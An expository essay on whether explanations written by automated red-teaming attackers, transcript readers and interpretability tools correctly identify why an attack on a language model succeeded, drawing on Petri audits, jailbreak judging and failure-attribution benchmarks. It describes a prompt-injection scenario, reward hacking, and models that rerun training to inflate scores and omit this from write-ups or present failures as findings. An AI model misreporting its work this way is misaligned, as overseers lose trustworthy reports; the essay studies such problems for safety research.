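# Are model-written explanations of why an attack succeeded trustworthy evidence?

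## What would make an explanation of a successful attack true?

Red teaming means attacking a system so that its makers can find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. AI systems now do part of this work on large language models, the models behind chatbots and software agents. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained a model to attack any target, including models it had not encountered before, so that the company could measure and improve how well its own models resist attacks.

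Three roles recur in these set-ups. The *target model* is the system under attack, the *attacker model* searches for inputs that make the target misbehave, and the *judge model* decides whether an attack succeeded. Automated audits, which look for bad tendencies more broadly, use similar roles. In Petri, an open-source testing toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025, an "auditor" model plays out scenarios with the target, and a judge model scores the transcripts. A *transcript* is the full record of a run, including the target's tool calls (its requests to outside software) and any reasoning it wrote down. Unlike an ordinary user, Petri's auditor can set the target's standing instructions, make up the results of its tool calls, and roll a conversation back to try a different approach.

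Such a run produces a report that an attack worked, often with a reason. Suppose the target is an assistant that handles office documents. The attacker plants an instruction in one, the target carries it out, and the report reads, "It worked because the document looked official."

The explanation "the attack worked because the document looked official" makes two claims, and they need different evidence. A judge model or a person can confirm that the attack worked by reading the transcript and checking whether the target followed the planted instruction. The reason is harder to confirm. The document looked official, but it was also long, politely worded, and placed late in the conversation, and any of these could have contributed. A hundred successes with the same document would be strong evidence that the attack works, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of the official look, because the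 other features were present every time too.

A *causal account* states what made the target fail, not just that it failed. A wrong account can lead to the wrong response. Aditya Singh and Gerson Kroiz (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine a lab that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. This looks like scheming, but the agent may have made a mistake, and the two call for different responses. *Model Incrimination* makes the general point that concerning behaviour is not enough to establish misalignment, because confusion can produce the same behaviour.

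### Who writes the account

Four kinds of author can supply the "because", and each works from different material.

The attacker model can compare its failed attempts with the one that succeeded. If ten plain documents failed and an official-looking one got through, that's a clue to why it worked. But the attacker varied its documents to get one through, so it had no reason to change one thing at a time. It also has no access to the target's internal computation or training data, and it sees the target's reasoning only where the set-up exposes it.

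One way to explain a successful attack is to ask the target model, since the failure happened inside it. The model's account of its own behaviour is called a *self-explanation*. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out that the model writes this explanation in a new pass, with its earlier answer already in the context, and that nothing guarantees this pass draws on whatever caused the answer. The explanation may therefore be a *post-hoc rationalisation*, a justification that fits the behaviour but did not produce it. Researchers disagree about whether the target has any *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, hold that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026),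 in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models have some privileged access, because a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than explanations from other models do.

Another model can read the transcript afterwards and explain why the attack succeeded. It may be the same model that acted as judge, but explaining a failure is a different job from detecting one. Its explanation depends on what was logged. An agent builds its answer from stored memories, retrieved documents, tool results and the rules it runs under. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they run, describes how operators who log only the final answer or action may retrain a model when they should have quarantined a poisoned memory. Even a complete log can miss a cause, because, as Eftekharizadeh argues, a cue may shape the model's behaviour without ever being mentioned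 in the transcript.

The remaining source of explanations is a tool that describes the target's *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. One such tool is the *natural-language autoencoder*. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how one copy of the model turns an activation into prose and another tries to rebuild the activation from that prose alone. Training favours prose that allows a close rebuild. Because the tool works from activations, it can pick up things that the target never wrote down, but it also invents details. Readers can check its claims about the text more easily than its claims about the target's inner reasoning, because they can compare the former with the text itself. A close rebuild is evidence about what an activation contained, but it doesn't show whether the contents affected what the target did next.

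### Four meanings of "why"

Even if an author could see everything, "why did the attack work?" could still mean at least four different things. The answers below are invented for the document case.

| What "why" asks | A possible answer | The repair it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the input mattered? | The official-looking heading | Strip or flag such headings |
| What reasoning led to the act? | The target treated the document as coming from its operator | Mark clearly which sources may give instructions |
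| Which internal computation produced it? | A pattern of activations that normally goes with operator instructions appeared on the planted text | Monitor that pattern, or alter it |
| What in training caused it? | Training examples rewarded obedience to official-looking text | Change the examples |

All four answers could be true together. Three of the questions have their own research fields. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how separate communities came to attribute a model's behaviour to features of the input, components inside the network, or items in the training data. Its list does not include reasoning, but people usually explain each other's behaviour that way, and language models readily produce sentences like "it treated the document as coming from its operator".

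The idea that one behaviour has several explanations is much older than language models. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Marr's levels don't line up with the four here, but in both schemes an answer to one question shouldn't be taken as an answer to another.

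Explanations most often leave out the level of training. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) finds that accounts of how a model came to be the way it is are "largely forgotten" in the literature on explainable AI. Such accounts are useful because they may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake. An attack's success may also have no single cause at any level. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists data, training goals, network design, surrounding safeguards and the conversation itself as factors that interact when an AI system does something surprising.

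A harmless case from Anthropic shows how an explanation can be right at one level and wrong at another. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that drew a Russian reply contained the word "vodka", and a reader of the transcript might reasonably blame that word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Their tool's descriptions of the model's activations had mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated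 replies, and they later found such data.

The explanation "the model took the user for a Russian speaker because of the word vodka" is probably right about what the model inferred but wrong about why, or at least the swap shows that the word was not needed. A developer who believed the whole explanation might have started filtering words and left the faulty data in place. The swap does not identify the cue that did matter, if there was a single one. The discovery of the faulty data is strong circumstantial evidence about the origin of the behaviour, but the direct test would be to retrain the model without that data.

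### Plausible, faithful, accurate

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is true. *Faithfulness* is how well a self-explanation reflects what drove the behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made this distinction early and warned that confusing the two is dangerous. One example it gives is a component that learns to write explanations by imitating those written by people. The component gets good at sounding like a person with reasons, but nothing in that training ties its words to the decision it is supposed to explain.

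Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two internal paths that combine to give 95, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the one. This explanation is plausible, and the method is a correct way to add, but it isn't the one the model used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people, but had to learn to do them without such a guide.

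Most of what an attacker model writes about a successful attack describes another system, the target, so it should be judged by its *accuracy* (whether it matches what happened in the target) rather than its faithfulness. The same goes for explanations from a transcript reader or an activation-describing tool. An attacker's report can also mix claims about the target with self-explanation. "I made the document look official because I expected the target to defer to it" is a self-explanation, and it may be faithful to how the attacker picked its approach. If the report adds that "the target deferred to it because it looked official", that claim about the target may be false even though the attack succeeded, since the document may have worked for a reason the attacker never considered.

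Faithfulness and accuracy are still hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness with proxies, each of which rests on its own assumptions, and the results can differ across tasks and models. A reader can judge plausibility immediately, and that ease is a good reason to be wary of it.

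### What a causal account predicts

We can work out what would make an explanation of an attack true without settling what goes on inside the model, because causal claims have consequences we can check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* states the common-sense idea that if one thing causes another, changing the cause in the right way should change the effect. Its stock example is a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the arrival of a storm, so the reading and the storm go together, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

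An official-looking heading could accompany successful attacks without contributing to them. The attacker might have used such headings only in its longest documents, and the length might have caused the success. Explaining a success by saying "because the document looked official" therefore makes a prediction about documents the target hasn't yet been shown. If the official look were removed and nothing else changed, the target should obey less often. The prediction concerns how often the target obeys because a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. Changing nothing else is difficult, since deleting a heading also shortens the document. If the attack then fails, the change in length could still be the reason.

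Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, test an explanation in a case that doesn't involve an attack. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a small piece of code could return. One explanation was that the names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the error. When the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", a *counterfactual edit*, the error nearly vanished. Mayne and colleagues base their definition of faithfulness on the same idea. A faithful explanation should make its reader better at predicting what the model will do when the input changes slightly. By this measure, "the target was manipulated" explains almost nothing, because it doesn't indicate which change to the document would have made the attack fail.

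What an explanation predicts depends on which "why" it answers. A claim about reasoning, such as that the target treated the document as coming from its operator, predicts that quite different documents will also work if they give the same impression. Testing a claim about internal computation or training requires changing the network or the training data instead of the document. Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers test all three of their kinds of attribution in a similar way. They remove or alter part of the input, a component of the network, or some of the training data (then retrain), and measure the difference. Evidence from one kind of change doesn't automatically carry over to another. Karvonen and colleagues are careful to treat their explanations as claims about behaviour only. Renaming the parameters showed that the names mattered to Gemma's answer, but not which computation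 they set off inside the network or what in Gemma's training had made it rely on them so readily.

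## How do automated attackers come to explain their successes?

An automated attacker works in a loop. It proposes an input, the target replies, and a judge model or a simple program scores the reply. Before trying again, the attacker may write itself a short note on what seemed to help or hurt. When it succeeds or runs out of budget, someone gets a report. In the document example, the attacker might send a plain document, and the target might ignore the planted instruction. The attacker might then note that the document "looked too informal" and make the next one look official. If that one works, the note can go into the report as the explanation.

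*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) traces loops of this kind back to PAIR, a 2023 method in which a language model keeps rewriting its attack in response to the target's answers. TAP (2024) searched several branches and pruned some. AutoRedTeamer (2025) added a lasting memory of strategies, which can preserve a mistaken lesson after the attack that produced it has ended.

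### What current systems ask for

A Petri audit starts from a seed instruction, a short paragraph describing what to test. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. According to Meridian's documentation, *Inspect Petri*, the auditor invents a user from the seed instruction and drives the conversation for up to 30 turns by default, rolling it back when the target resists. The judge then scores the transcript on as many as 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

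According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and justifies any score above 1 by citing particular messages. It also writes a summary of what the auditor tried and how the target responded, plus a list of highlights. The judge sees the branches that the auditor abandoned as well as the final one, so it has a record of the failed attempts.

None of this output has to explain why the target behaved as it did, since the justifications only point to where it did something concerning. But when a summary puts "the auditor made the document look official" just before "the target complied", readers can easily infer that the first caused the second, even if the judge meant only to give the order of events. The auditor's thinking about what to change next is in a separate view of the log.

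Dheekonda and his co-authors built an agent for the security company Dreadnode that comes closer to producing a finished report. An operator types a goal in ordinary language. The agent picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs them, grades the findings by severity and matches them to published security and risk frameworks. The operator can then ask for changes, such as focusing on partial failures. The grades and dashboards show which attacks succeeded and how serious they were.

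In a trial on Meta's model Llama Scout, about 85% of the agent's attacks succeeded. Dheekonda and colleagues describe the most severe finding as a demonstration that social engineering can get around safety training. Unlike the success rate, which was measured, this explanation is a theory of why one attack worked.

### Why the notes needn't be true

The judge scores the target's next reply, but nobody scores the attacker's note. The attacker builds on the note if the score rises and drops it if the score falls. If developers also train the attacker on its scores, training will favour the kinds of notes that tend to come before a success. True notes should do well under this selection, since an attacker that understands its target has an advantage, but false notes can also survive in several ways.

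An automated attacker can change several things at once and credit the wrong one. Human researchers nearly made this kind of mistake in a study of Petri. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave auditors transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark, expecting the auditors to learn the target's habits. One behaviour they studied was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on coding tasks that were impossible to complete properly. The transcripts raised the reward-hacking score in all four pairings of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10.

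But the auditors had also received the benchmark's abstract, as context for the transcripts. Slater and colleagues ran an extra comparison, with 20 audits for each pairing, in which they supplied the abstract alone, and most of the increase in scores remained. The explanation that the auditor had learned the target's habits would have seemed natural but been mostly wrong. An attacker trying to raise its score has no reason to run such a comparison.

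Chance can also produce false notes, because the target can answer the same input differently each time. Suppose it obeys a planted instruction 20% of the time, regardless of how the document looks. An attacker that makes ten attempts, changing something irrelevant each time, has an 89% chance of at least one success. Whatever it changed just before that success will look like the cause.

Failures can mislead as well. In one of Slater's audits, the auditor wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no real audit took place, and the target got the lowest possible score for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the developers made the test scenarios more realistic. After reading the transcripts, the developers thought this was probably because the tempting opportunities now came later, among mundane material,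 and some targets missed or ignored them. An attacker could easily mistake either kind of low score for resistance, and then draw the wrong lesson from comparing its failures with its successes. Meridian Labs tells Petri's users to check whether the audit itself went wrong before they interpret any score of the target.

It's worse if the writer of the explanation never sees the failures. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, shows how this can happen. In one setup, Petri runs 106 scenarios three times each, giving about 318 transcripts per target. A judge scores them for concerning and bizarre behaviour, and an investigating agent gets access to the top 50, with a summary of each. This is a sensible way to find trouble quickly, but a poor basis for explaining it. If 45 of the 50 transcripts contained an official-looking document, the agent might conclude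 that the look mattered, but such documents could be just as common among the 268 transcripts it can't see.

Reporting only the best result adds another distortion. Suppose 20 versions of a document are each tried five times on a target that obeys every version 20% of the time. The chance that at least one version succeeds three or more times is roughly 70%. If a report calls that version "60% effective" and explains what is special about it, the explanation is wrong, because the version did better only by luck. Readers can't recognize this unless the report also gives the number of versions tried.

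A second success usually does little to confirm an attacker's explanation of the first. Suppose the attacker credits a success to a document's official look, writes another official-looking document, and succeeds again. The new document probably resembles the old one in length, tone and placement too. Suppose also that the official look and the length start out as equally likely explanations. If the look was responsible, the new document has a 60% chance of working. If the length was responsible, it has a 55% chance, because the attacker kept it long. The second success then raises the probability that the look was responsible from 50% to about 52%. A short official-looking document would be a much better test, but the attacker has no reason to risk a failure to learn the answer.

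Even if the second document had failed, the attacker might have kept its note and attributed the failure to the document not looking official enough.

### When the success is a mistake

So far the successes themselves have been real. Sometimes the judge is wrong about that, and the attacker then explains something that didn't happen.

Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, studied this for jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to help with requests it should refuse. Human annotators sorted 400 pairs of harmful questions and model answers into failures, partial successes and successes. The researchers then compared the labels with the verdicts of several automated methods, including their own. Their method, JADES, splits each question into at most five sub-questions, discards irrelevant sentences from the answer, and scores how well the rest answers each sub-question. The final score is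 a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score from 0 to 1 on sub-question $i$, and $w_i$ is that sub-question's weight. The weights add up to 1. JADES counts a total of 0.25 or less as a failure.

When partial successes counted as successes, JADES agreed with the annotators on 98.5% of the pairs. The other methods did at least 9% worse, so even the best of them disagreed with the annotators about one time in ten. JADES's agreement fell to 86.3% when it had to distinguish partial successes from full ones.

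Chu and colleagues then used JADES to re-score five well-known attacks on four models. One attack's success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from a previously reported 93% to 69%. For every attack, at most a quarter of the successes were full successes. This share tended to be lowest for the attacks that reworded the original question most heavily, and it was only 5% for PAIR against one model. The new figures also come from an automated judge, and the models are older, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in a current audit, but they show how much a success rate can depend on the judge.

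The reasons for the errors matter more for causal accounts. Some automated methods look for an agreeable opening phrase or toxic language, and either can appear in an answer that doesn't help the attacker. Judge models that grade the whole answer at once can be misled by confident but empty instructions, irrelevant text carried over from the attacker's prompt, or incorrect details. Chu's team also built a fact-checking version of JADES. On 200 answers to questions with reference answers from Wikipedia, it reached 97% accuracy, more than 10% better than the version without the checks.

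An attacker optimizing for a judge's score can stumble on wording that the judge wrongly scores higher. The attacker may then note that the new wording "weakened the target's resistance". This explanation may be completely wrong about the target and still happen to describe something that raises the score. Attacks based on it will keep scoring well, so the judge's feedback won't correct it.

Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Slater's study averaged the judgments of three models. Their agreement on the target's behaviour was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers didn't compare the judges with people. Judging is easier when the planted instruction calls for a definite act, such as sending an email, because the transcript will show whether the target tried to do it.

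### How frontier models write up research

Working out why an attack succeeded is a small piece of research. In the autumn of 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested how well recent models do research. Its tasks weren't attacks, but some of the models' failures closely fit an automated attacker's situation.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Both models struggled and repeated nearly identical training runs, which could make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained the new methods' mechanisms in detail, although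 those mechanisms had little effect.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye don't settle how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person who read only the write-up would have found a detailed explanation of an improvement that was partly or wholly noise, and would have missed the evidence against it in the log.

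*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a different mistake by a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automated attacker would make the same mistake if it cut off the target's replies and reported that the target had learned to stay silent.

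Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the six, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, reuse existing ideas and miss the key findings. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will investigate something well.

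If attackers have these habits too, they will often report the first explanation that fits, and it will often be a familiar one. Text about manipulation contains many ready-made theories, such as deference to authority or confusion over roles, and a model that has learned from such text can apply one to almost any successful attack. The theory will sometimes be right, but a model that had never seen this particular target could have produced it just as easily, much as Claude's account of carrying the one came from how people do sums.

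### What the notes are good for

The notes are still worth writing. A note takes only a few sentences, while a careful experiment may need many runs of the target. The attacker needs some reason to choose what to try next, and even a wrong reason can be useful. For example, the attacker might credit a document's official look when its length is what worked. If official-looking documents also tend to be longer, following that explanation will still lead the attacker to more documents that succeed.

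Slater found that giving auditors the abstract made them much better at drawing out reward hacking, even though it described a benchmark and contained no record of how the particular target behaved. But in a second scenario, which described reward hacking in different terms, the transcripts and abstract together gave the auditors no clear benefit.

A note that works in only one setting may be good enough for an attacker. A developer who wants to repair the target can use the same note as a suggestion for what to test, and it's more useful for that if the log also records failed attempts and how many times the attacker tried each version.

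## Can a model find the cause of a failure by reading the transcript?

After an attack succeeds, a developer can give the log to a model that took no part in the run and ask what went wrong. This model isn't scored on whether the next attack works, so it avoids some of the attacker's problems, but it can only use what the log contains. Researchers have mostly tested this on ordinary failures, where a team of AI agents gets a task wrong and a model has to name the step responsible, which is called *failure attribution*.

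### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced a benchmark for it called Who&When. The benchmark has 184 logs of failed runs in which agents took turns working on a real-world question. Logs from automatically assembled teams have at most 10 steps, while the rest, from a hand-built system called Magentic-One, have up to 130.

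The reader has to find the *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. The error is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. This is a causal claim of the kind we want about attacks.

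But nobody made the corrections, so the "correct" answers are expert predictions of what would have happened if someone had. Three experts read the logs, named an agent and a step for each, and marked the answers they were unsure about, which were 15% to 30% of the total depending on the expert. They discussed those answers until they all agreed, then checked each other's work. The whole process took about 84 hours.

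The researchers then tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. All-at-once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while step-by-step was best at naming the step, with only 14.2%. On the short logs, all-at-once found the right step less often than random guessing, which would be right 19% of the time. On the longest logs, all three methods were close to zero.

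The totals were more useful than the individual judgments. In the hand-built system, all three methods attributed the most failures to the same agent as the annotators did. A developer with hundreds of failures could use a model's totals to decide where to look first, even though the model is usually wrong about the exact step.

### What raised the scores

Newer models are much better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models named the annotated step in 43% to 52% of short logs and 25% to 39% of long ones. The percentages suggest that the test used only 28 long logs, so I wouldn't rank the models by their scores on long logs.

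Careful procedure also helps. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, used a method based on causal inference to identify the step with 36.2% accuracy. The highest published step accuracy for all 184 logs appears to be 52.7%, with 72.3% for the agent, from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *DeFA*. GLM-5.2, the model DeFA used, scored only 17.9% on the step when it read each log all at once, so the gain came from how DeFA organises the reading.

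DeFA first maps which steps used the output of which earlier steps. It cuts long logs into segments and shows the model one segment in full, with summaries of the others. The model lists suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources, and follows it forward to see whether later steps adopted the error or corrected it. The last check is whether a correct alternative was available at each candidate step and whether taking it would have prevented the failure. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film while comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA connected the three steps and identified the comparison as the cause, as the annotators had.

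Readers also do better with fuller logs. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they were given. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of its cases from these logs. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the agents' inputs for 220 failures. Step accuracy rose from 17% to 30% when the reader could see those inputs and a description of the system, and to 33% when it could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

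Finding the step is only part of explaining the failure. Deng's team also tested DeFA on 300 logs from Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as having 12,000 failed runs. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time but chose the right kind of error from a fixed list only 41.0% of the time. Giving an explanation such as "the document looked official" is closer to choosing the kind of error, but without a fixed list to choose from.

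### Where the right answers come from

All these scores depend on the labels being right. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 Who&When cases and found the label uncertain in 14, including seven with no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Many of the uncertain cases contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly.

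*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a failure can have several defensible causes. Three experts independently marked every step in 289 logs and gave reasons. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 56.1% were blamed by only one and 16.2% by all three. The researchers ranked the steps by how many experts blamed them instead of forcing a consensus. They then ran each model three times, ranked its answers in the same way, and compared its ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

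In and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. This criticism is fair, because if either of two corrections would have prevented the failure, a model that names either one is correct. But their scores measure whether models pick the steps that experts blame. Such agreement shows that a step looks like a plausible cause to both, but the step may have made no difference to the outcome.

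Agreement among models has the same weakness. *CausalFlow* (2026) reports both kinds of check for a set of maths problems. A panel of models endorsed 65% of the steps its method blamed. For 72% of the blamed steps, at least one change to the step turned the failure into a success. This second rate is evidence about causes, and it ranged from 68% to 84% across four benchmarks.

Rerunning a task with one step corrected is therefore a better test. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, edits an instruction or plan at the suspected point, keeps everything before it, and lets the agents continue. This confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations but left the rest undecided. Restarting the whole task gives weaker evidence because, as *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out, the new run may take a different course and succeed without anyone having corrected the original fault.

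Even a rerun from the right point can succeed by luck. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, allow for this by measuring the net gain from a correction:

$$R_e = p_e(h_t, a') - p_e(h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $a_t$ is the original action and $a'$ is its replacement. The function $p_e$ gives the probability that agent $e$ succeeds when it continues from a given history and action. Suppose an agent would succeed 40% of the time after the original action and 50% after the replacement. The replacement adds only 10 percentage points, so one successful rerun does not prove that the original action caused the failure.

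The answer also depends on which agent does the rerun. Liao and Liang used reruns by a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, to choose corrections for a smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B. In a simulated household, these corrections raised the smaller model's chance of success by 25 points less than corrections chosen from its own reruns. The larger model could sometimes recover without help, so its reruns didn't show what the smaller one needed. By the same logic, a change that stops an attack on one target may not stop it on another. On a separate set of household failures, corrections chosen by a model that only read the log fell 53 points short, partly because the log didn't show what was inside closed containers. When the researchers told the model the contents, its corrections still fell 19 points short.

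Some disagreements are about what "cause" means, and no rerun can settle them. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Correcting either step would save the run. Under Who&When's rule, the first agent is the cause because its error came earlier, while under Chen and colleagues' rule it is the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed. The same ambiguity arises when an attack gets past both a filter and the target.

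Benchmark makers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the error themselves. Who&When Pro adds an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step, then lets the run continue. But planted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately, so it can't compare one step with another. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of runs of a second. In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error in almost every run.

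Xu and Gao fine-tuned small models on the labels from that first system. These models scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points, but they had started below 60%. The classifier's success shows that a high score is possible without checking one step against another. It doesn't prove that the traces are artificial, since the text of a step may state the mistake plainly.

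This makes the best scores on planted errors hard to interpret. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to find the faulty step from the activations of a model reading the log. The system reached 91.4% on the planted errors in Who&When Pro, after training on other logs from that benchmark. It reached only 45.4% on the short logs and 33.3% on the long logs of Who&When, where the agents made their own mistakes. Part of the gap may come from the different training data, but the lower figures are still a better guide to how such a method would do on natural failures in a new system.

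### What happens inside the reader

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have detected the evidence. Zheng and colleagues studied seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, as they read failure logs. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recognise the annotated step. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the best prompting method found the step in 14% of the short logs, while the probe found it in 48%.

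The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. To test whether the model could use the information, they looked for parts of the network that tended to attend to the annotated step. They then fed the step those parts selected into other parts that help write the answer. Accuracy on the short logs rose from 14% to 30%, so at least some of the information could influence the answer.

The name may still be too strong. The probe was trained on the labels, so it may have learned what annotators tend to blame, much as Xu and Gao's classifier learned what planted errors look like. Researchers would need to test it on labels from reruns to know whether it had found causes. The results also come from small models, and the recent frontier models do about as well as the probes with prompting alone. The activations come from the model reading the log, so they don't show what happened inside the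 system that failed.

### Explanations that accept the action

A reader can also make a mistake by accepting the premise of the question. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, studied an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimates, latest observation and action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action for a human operator. The explainers tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model.

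In the first test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten steps in a row. None of the 30 explanations, ten from each model, mentioned a problem. At the last step, GPT-4o wrote that the agent had raised generation because demand was above the forecast, but true demand was 120 megawatts below the forecast. GPT-4o was right that the agent had acted on a high reading, but did not notice that the reading was false. A model explaining an attack could similarly describe the target's response to a document correctly without noticing that someone had tampered with the document.

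In the second test, the researchers picked 20 cases per explainer in which the agent had moved generation the wrong way, even though its own planner rated the opposite direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The figures in the explanations were correct, but the models used them to make the action sound cautious or sensible.

The study is small and used older models, and its uncertainty ranges are wide, at 58% to 92% for GPT-4o and Claude and 76% to 99% for Gemini. Raval and colleagues didn't record how they chose the 20 cases, and they settled the exact definition of a wrong action after the experiment. The false readings shifted the agent's estimate by at most 490 megawatts, not far above its usual error of about 403, so a simple alarm might have missed them too. The prompt's wording also encouraged the model to justify the action.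 The researchers asked why the agent had chosen it and told the model to focus on "the practical grid implications, not the math". They didn't try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the data.

Even so, people who investigate attacks often ask the same kind of question. When they ask "Why did the official-looking heading work?", they assume that the heading made the attack succeed. They could instead ask "What differs between this attempt and the ones that failed?", which lets the reader name something other than the heading.

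### From failed tasks to successful attacks

Failure attribution applies best to attacks that pass through many visible steps. Suppose a search tool retrieves a planted document, a filter approves it, one agent summarises it and another sends an email. A reader can try to find where the attacker's instruction entered and which check should have stopped it. The benchmarks roughly indicate how often a reader would name the right step, and they suggest that the log should include what each component received.

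But in a simpler attack, the target reads one document and obeys it. Identifying the step that caused the failure is then trivial, because there is only one candidate step. The developer wants to know which feature of the document mattered and what it triggered inside the network. None of these benchmarks tests whether a reader can distinguish between features that reached the target in the same step.

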